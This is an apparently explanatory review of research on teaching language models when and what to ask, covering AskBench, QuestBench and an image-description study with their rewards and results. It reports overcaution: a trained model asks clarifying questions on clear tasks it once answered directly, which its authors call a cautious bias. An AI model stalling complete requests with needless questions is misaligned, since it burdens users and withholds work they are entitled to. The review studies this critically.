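CIGAsk's training data contains far more clear requests than ambiguous ones. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) show what can happen when every training request is missing details. To build their benchmark, AskBench, they had a language model remove or blur important details in exam questions with known answers. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about a patient with chest pain. A list records each missing detail, and a simulated user reveals a detail only when asked for it.

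They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on requests of this kind. The model earns 1 point for a question that covers all the missing details and 0.8 for one that covers some of them, and it loses 0.8 for one that covers none. It loses 2 points for answering when it should still be gathering information. On the last turn, it earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 for asking another question. Training includes no complete requests, so the model never earns points for answering one directly.

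On AskBench's 400 incomplete questions, the trained model answered 61.5% correctly, up from 33.2%. It had obtained every missing detail before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. Part of the accuracy gain may not come from asking better questions, because accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical exam questions, where the model asked nothing. A jump that large for a 7B model could mean that the training and test questions overlapped.

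The ask rates are more direct evidence about the link between the two abilities. IN3, a separate test, contains vague and clear tasks for AI agents. After training, the model asked at least one question on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks without asking, down from 100%. These rates are consistent with a test of 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones, which would mean the model asked about five more vague tasks and three more clear ones than before. A version trained to correct users' false claims asked about all of the vague tasks and half of the clear ones.

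With so few tasks, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction is as expected from the reward. The model learned to ask for missing details but not to recognize when none were missing. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can adjust to suit how burdensome interaction is. Their reward has no obvious setting for this, and adding complete requests to the training data, as CIGAsk does, would be a more natural remedy.

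### Finding the missing fact and noticing that one is missing

The two abilities are also separate in models without special training. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested models on reasoning problems that each lack one fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. The model chooses from a list of questions, and only asking how many eggs she had at the start would settle the problem. Because each problem is a set of variables and rules, a program can work out which questions are right.

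The problems cover logic, planning the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks, and school maths in words or equations. The best models chose the right question in almost every equation problem but in no more than half of the logic and planning problems. A model that could solve the complete problem didn't necessarily choose the right question. When the researchers kept only the logic problems whose complete versions a model could solve, its success at choosing the question hardly changed.

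In another test, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve each one or reply "not sure" if information was missing. They scored the replies with F1, which is high only if a model flags most of the incomplete problems and few of the complete ones. The table compares the two abilities for two models on the equation problems, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

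| Model | Chose the right question | F1 for noticing missing information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 22.4 |
| Flagging problems at random | – | 42.9 |

GPT-4o and Gemini could nearly always find the missing fact when shown a list of questions, but did worse than random flagging when they had to notice the gap themselves. Prompting GPT-4o to reason first raised its F1 to 83.7, so its failure was partly due to habit, but the same prompt lowered Gemini's F1 to 12.4. Of the planning problems, 41.8% lacked a necessary fact, but three leading models answered "not sure" in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases.

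Across all the models and problems, noticing that something was missing and choosing the right question were only weakly correlated. The coefficients were 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and 0.26 to 0.29 for maths, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. The true correlations are probably stronger, because scores on individual problems are noisy and noise weakens the measured correlation. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better on both tests. The study still gives a reason to measure the two abilities separately, but it doesn't show whether training one would improve the other.

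### A fixed number of questions and a free choice

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026) comes closest to testing this with a different kind of task. It trained Qwen3-8B to question a user who wants a picture. A program breaks a detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 facts, hides 1 to 15 of them and writes a short request from the rest. The assistant asks exactly as many questions as there are hidden facts, then writes a full description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the hidden facts in that description.

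Like CIGAsk, the study used GRPO-style training with a simulated user, but the assistant never had to decide during training whether to ask. On 78 test requests, the share of recovered facts rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before training, so the gain came from its questions, not from better guessing.

The researchers then let the assistant decide before each question whether to continue, with a limit of twice the number of hidden facts. It stopped too early. They trained one version with a simulated user who could lose patience and another with a user who could not, and tested each version with both types of user. The assistant got 0.45 to 4.78 fewer answers than with a fixed number of questions, and its recovery of the hidden facts was 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points lower. After the researchers adjusted for the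 number of questions, the differences in recovery were no longer statistically significant, so the questions were apparently about as good as before.

The training partly transferred. The original model rarely asked anything when it was free to choose, while the trained versions asked more and recovered 45 to 58 points more of the hidden facts. Practice at asking made the model more willing to ask, but not good at judging when it had enough information. The reward didn't penalize questions, so the model had no reason to stop early, and it got no practice at stopping. AskBench's training made a model ask about clear tasks, while this training made a model stop too soon on incomplete ones. In both cases, the model hadn't been trained for the decision it then had to make. The picture study has no complete requests, so it can't show whether the assistant would recognize that it needed no question.

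The study also tested the trained model with 76 participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant described six photographs to an assistant that would recreate them, using the original model in half the rounds and the trained one in the other half. Participants answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the original, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting pictures were also closer to the photographs. Compared with the picture generated from the participant's first request, similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the original, on a scale where 1 is identical.

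This is some of the best evidence that questions learned with a simulated user also work with people. The improvement in similarity is small, though, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants liked the pictures better. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and participants' answers about 17 words longer, so each question took more effort to answer. In the simulated conversations, 31% of the answers to one trained version's questions revealed two or more hidden facts, which suggests the model had learned to ask about several things at once.

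In the sessions with people, the assistant asked a question on every turn, up to 15, and the participant decided when to stop. The sessions therefore did not test the assistant's judgement about when to ask, which had been its weaker ability in the simulation.
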